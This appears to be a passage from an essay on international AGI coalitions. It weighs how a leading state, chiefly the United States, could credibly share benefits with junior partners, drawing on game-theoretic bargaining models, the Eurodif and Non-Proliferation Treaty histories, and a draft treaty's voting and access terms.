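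Iran itself canceled the agreement after the 1979 revolution, because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first. When Iran asked for its uranium in 1991, it was under Western sanctions, and France replied that the contract had expired the year before. Iran got its loan back with interest, $1.6 billion in all, and remained a part-owner of Eurodif. FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* describes a 40% stake in a company that held 25% of Eurodif, which comes to 10% of the whole. Iran has since cited France's refusal as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

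French law alone governed Eurodif, and only France had access to the technology. Urenco, a similar venture by Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, operates under an international agreement that gives the partners more equal status. Eurodif also took Iran's money years before it was due to deliver anything. A junior member of an AGI coalition would face the same delay, and would also have stopped training its own frontier models.

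### Why a promise about AGI is hard to believe

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the problems they describe would also trouble US allies. AGI could make a country so rich and strong that penalties which look serious today would no longer matter to it, and the people in charge may change, or may want different things once they have overwhelming power.

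Expensive gestures of goodwill don't solve either problem, because a government that planned to betray its partners would have even more to gain from their trust and so would make the same gestures. Public promises are a little better, because breaking one damages a country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to foreigners, and other countries might be unable to.

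Patell and Guest think a more promising approach is to ensure that the United States would lose something by betraying the others. It could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. But the chips might not be worth enough to deter it. If the prize is worth $25 trillion, as in the earlier example, the United States would gain $12 trillion by taking the 48% that Forethought's draft treaty leaves for everyone else. The three million chips in Leicht's proposal would cost at most $300 billion, or 2.5% of that. Losing them would have to hurt the United States far more than their price suggests. It might if the United States still needed them to run its AI, but a country with AGI could probably replace them before long.

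Partners don't need complete certainty, though, because they may doubt that AGI would give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States would build it first, or that it would abuse its position. Patell and Guest point out that modest reassurance could be enough for such states, and that it might only have to last until others caught up.

### A bargain that keeps the threat alive

Another way to deal with mistrust is to compensate the state that is behind before anyone has AGI. Stafford and Trager model two states that can pay for research in each period. Research sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. The race ends when a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, at a time neither state can predict. The winner then gets a lasting benefit, and the loser suffers lasting harm.

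The states can avoid racing if the one behind stops its research and the leader shares technology in return. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing permanently. The leader gets to be first, the state behind gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

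Paying the state behind to stop racing fails because the gap grows as the leader keeps making discoveries. Suppose the leader would stop paying once it was ten discoveries ahead, because its rival would then have no hope of catching up. A rival nine behind would expect the payments to end soon and would start racing while it still could. The leader, expecting this, would not pay at nine, so the rival would start racing at eight. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so the deal never begins. A single large payment fails too, because the state behind can take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology avoids the problem because the state behind remains just as able to resume the race, so the leader always has the same reason to keep sharing.

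Payments work in some versions of the model, including some where sharing fails. If discoveries are slow, for example, the payments may last so long that the state behind would rather keep collecting them than gamble. Sharing does better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

The size of the gap matters because both sides must prefer the deal to a race. In one of Stafford and Trager's illustrations, a state that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If the follower is three or more behind, the leader prefers to race because it will probably win anyway. Both accept the deal only when the gap is exactly two. This pattern appears when the stakes are high and ordinary AI is valuable enough that even a hopeless follower would keep doing research. If ordinary AI is worth less, a state that is far enough behind gives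 up with or without a deal.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology, but many other countries objected to a permanent division between countries with the bomb and those without. Several of the objectors could have built a bomb within a few years. Starting in 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to promise cooperation on civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. The historian Dane Swango disputes that this was a real exchange, noting that the United States also helped some countries that stayed outside the treaty. Some studies find that states receiving civilian help are more likely to seek weapons, although one of them finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons program less likely.

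The model is less useful for understanding what happens after AGI. The leader keeps its final discovery, and the state behind still suffers the consequences of losing. The state behind accepts second place in exchange for benefits before AGI. That may satisfy a risk-neutral state that would probably have lost anyway, but not one that regards second place as the end of its independence.

### What a better offer would have to contain

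*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) distinguishes three things a leader could share: resources, access and profits. Profits are probably the easiest to withhold, because they arrive last. Chips in a member's own data center are much harder to take back.

The table starts from the example with 50% trust, where joining was worth 0.02 and going solo was worth 0.03. Each change would raise the value of joining to 0.032, just enough to persuade a risk-neutral state.

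| Change to the offer | Amount needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share | 16% instead of 10% | The leader gains more by cheating |
| Guaranteed minimum | 0.015 whenever the state would otherwise get nothing | The coalition must pay even if it fails |
| Early benefits | 0.012 in every case | The state could take them and leave |
| Access that nobody can switch off | AI worth 0.06 even after a broken promise | Copies of the model could leak |
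| Voting rights | 80% trust instead of 50% | Votes may mean little after AGI |
| Contributions that members can't withdraw | A 64% chance of success instead of 40% | Members lose bargaining power |

If the prize is worth $25 trillion, early benefits of 0.012 of the prize would be $300 billion per state. No coalition could pay that much in cash to many members. Sharing technology is more practical, because a copy of a trained model costs the leader almost nothing to make and could be worth a great deal to the country that receives it.

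The amounts for a guaranteed minimum and for early benefits are similar because a minimum is credible only if it also comes early. If it were due later, the coalition might lose the race and have no profits to pay it from, or might break its promise.

*Access.* *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training, and each could then run its own copy. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, also recommend running models under national control, negotiating guarantees of access, and keeping a reserve of models that anyone can download. They note that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost access to American models in June 2026. Downloadable models are useful as a reserve but weaker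 than the best closed ones. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a downloadable model, broke through a simulated corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

Forethought's draft treaty takes nearly the opposite approach by splitting the model weights among the founders, so no member could run the model if the others refused. A compromise would be to give each member a complete copy of an older model, much as the leader in Stafford and Trager's bargain hands over older discoveries. The copy would gradually fall behind, but a hospital or tax office could keep using it after a dispute.

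Under Forethought's two-thirds voting rules, any four of the smaller founders could together block a major decision, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to put on its behavior, but none of them could do so alone. Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could block enforcement against itself. The other members would then have to rely on their kill switches.

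The draft's terms are also temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought favors this because AGI should help people design better institutions. But a small member would have to renegotiate its share just when the United States needed that member least. The offer would be more credible if no member's share or votes could change without its consent.

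Coalitions want members to commit their money and equipment permanently, because a project that could lose its suppliers at any time is less likely to succeed. But a member that can withdraw has a way to punish broken promises. The Netherlands, for example, could stop supplying chipmaking machines, at least until AGI helped someone else build them. Junior members would therefore do better to contribute in stages and ask the leader to commit first. Forethought's draft partly does this by putting half of the project's computing power outside the United States.

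None of the amounts in the table would satisfy a state that needs 0.20 to stay sovereign. A 16% share is still too little, and more trust in a 10% share doesn't help. To win over such a state, a coalition would have to focus on getting it past that threshold, perhaps with a larger share or with AI the state could use for its own defense.

### The dilemma of weakening the alternative

A leader can also leave its offer unchanged and make going solo less attractive, for example by restricting chip exports. Suppose this reduces the state's chance of winning from 5% to 3%. Its solo program, which still costs 0.02, is worth only 0.01, so a risk-neutral state joins even if it thinks the coalition has only a 50% chance of keeping its promise. Gan likewise finds that a follower takes longer to catch up if the leader slows its research or limits the knowledge it can copy.

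The same policy can lead a state that would have joined the coalition to gamble instead. Suppose a state needs 0.20 to stay sovereign and has other assets worth 0.10. If it trusts the coalition completely, a 10% share is just enough, so it joins. Now suppose the leader's restrictions also damage its economy and armed forces, cutting its other assets to 0.06. With the share, it has only 0.16, which is too little to stay sovereign. It therefore prefers a 3% chance of winning to none, even though the restrictions have also made the gamble worse.

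Restrictions that make the gamble less likely to succeed should work best on a state that compares average payoffs, particularly if they affect little besides its AGI program and the coalition's offer remains open. They are more likely to backfire if the state believes second place would be ruinous, or if the chips it loses also support its ordinary economy and defense. A state that already felt doomed will gamble either way, but the restrictions at least make it less likely to win. If only the winner can lose control of AGI, cutting the state's chance of winning from 5% to 3% removes two fifths of the danger it poses, but if a failed attempt is just as dangerous, the danger stays the same.

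A state that can't win the race may also gamble on war. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project to build superintelligence creates a serious risk of war unless rivals are unaware of its importance, don't know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. Restrictions that convince rivals they can't win could make an attack on the leader's data centers more tempting. Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might hope to keep such a war limited.

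Restrictions can also make the leader's promises less credible. In Stafford and Trager's illustration, the leader shared technology only while its rival was close enough to be a threat. If restrictions push the rival from two discoveries behind to three, the leader no longer has a reason to keep the bargain, and the rival can anticipate this. Restrictions are therefore less likely to provoke a gamble if the leader has already handed over something it can't take back.

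### Would less fear do more than a larger share?

For a state worried about its independence, lowering the share it needs from 0.20 to 0.10 is as good as raising the share it has from 0.10 to 0.20. The coalition can also lower the needed share for many more countries than it can give larger shares to, since a believable promise not to coerce anyone could reassure all of them at once.

Forethought's draft includes such a promise for any country that stops training frontier models, whether or not it joins. Patell and Guest suggest ways to strengthen it. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike. Both steps have limits. Developers can't yet make models refuse forbidden requests reliably, and foreign governments would struggle to confirm that the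 United States had no secret model that lacked these rules. Still, the steps could give an uncertain government some evidence of American intentions.

A less decisive prize would also weaken the motive to gamble, because losing would no longer mean ruin. But it could make a coalition harder to form. In our earlier example, the risk-neutral state left the coalition when losers received better spillovers. In Stafford and Trager's illustration, the obstacle was the leader. When they reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the state behind was willing to accept second place at any gap, but the leader was no longer willing to share, whatever the gap. Both kept racing and were still exposed to each other's accidents.

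So the best remedy depends on why the state is holding out. If it is frightened, reducing hostility and making second place safer would probably do more to persuade it than any share a large coalition could offer. If it mainly wants a good return, a larger or more reliable share would work better, and making second place more comfortable could even make it less willing to join.

### When the coalition can't tell who is bluffing

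A state bargaining for better terms has an incentive to claim that it fears for its independence. Suppose the coalition sees a 20% chance that a holdout really will gamble, and expects to lose 0.10 if it does. Conceding up to 0.02 to prevent the gamble would then be worthwhile. But if nine other members noticed and demanded the same, the concessions would total 0.20. They could cite Britain, whose own bomb helped it regain its nuclear partnership with the United States.

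The coalition could instead let every state choose between two packages, one with a larger share of the profits and the other with less money but more protection, such as computers on the member's own soil and a model that nobody could switch off. A state that wants money should take the first, and one that fears for its independence should take the second, so the coalition doesn't have to guess their motives. This would fail if the protective package were so valuable commercially that every state chose it. The coalition would then have spent more than necessary, though the frightened states would still have gotten what they needed.

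An offer that never expires encourages a state to try alone first, but a strict deadline could push a frightened state into a gamble. The coalition could reduce the profit share for late joiners while keeping the protective terms open to any state that stops training frontier models. A state holding out for a better deal would then lose money by waiting, but one that had chosen to gamble could still change its mind at any time.

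The coalition would also want to release benefits gradually, as it confirmed that the state had stopped. Stafford and Trager find that when transformative AI is far off or accidents would be very harmful, a sharing bargain can survive even if the leader can't detect secret research, because the lagging state gains little by cheating. As AGI gets closer, a secret program becomes more tempting, and the coalition has to rely much more on inspections.
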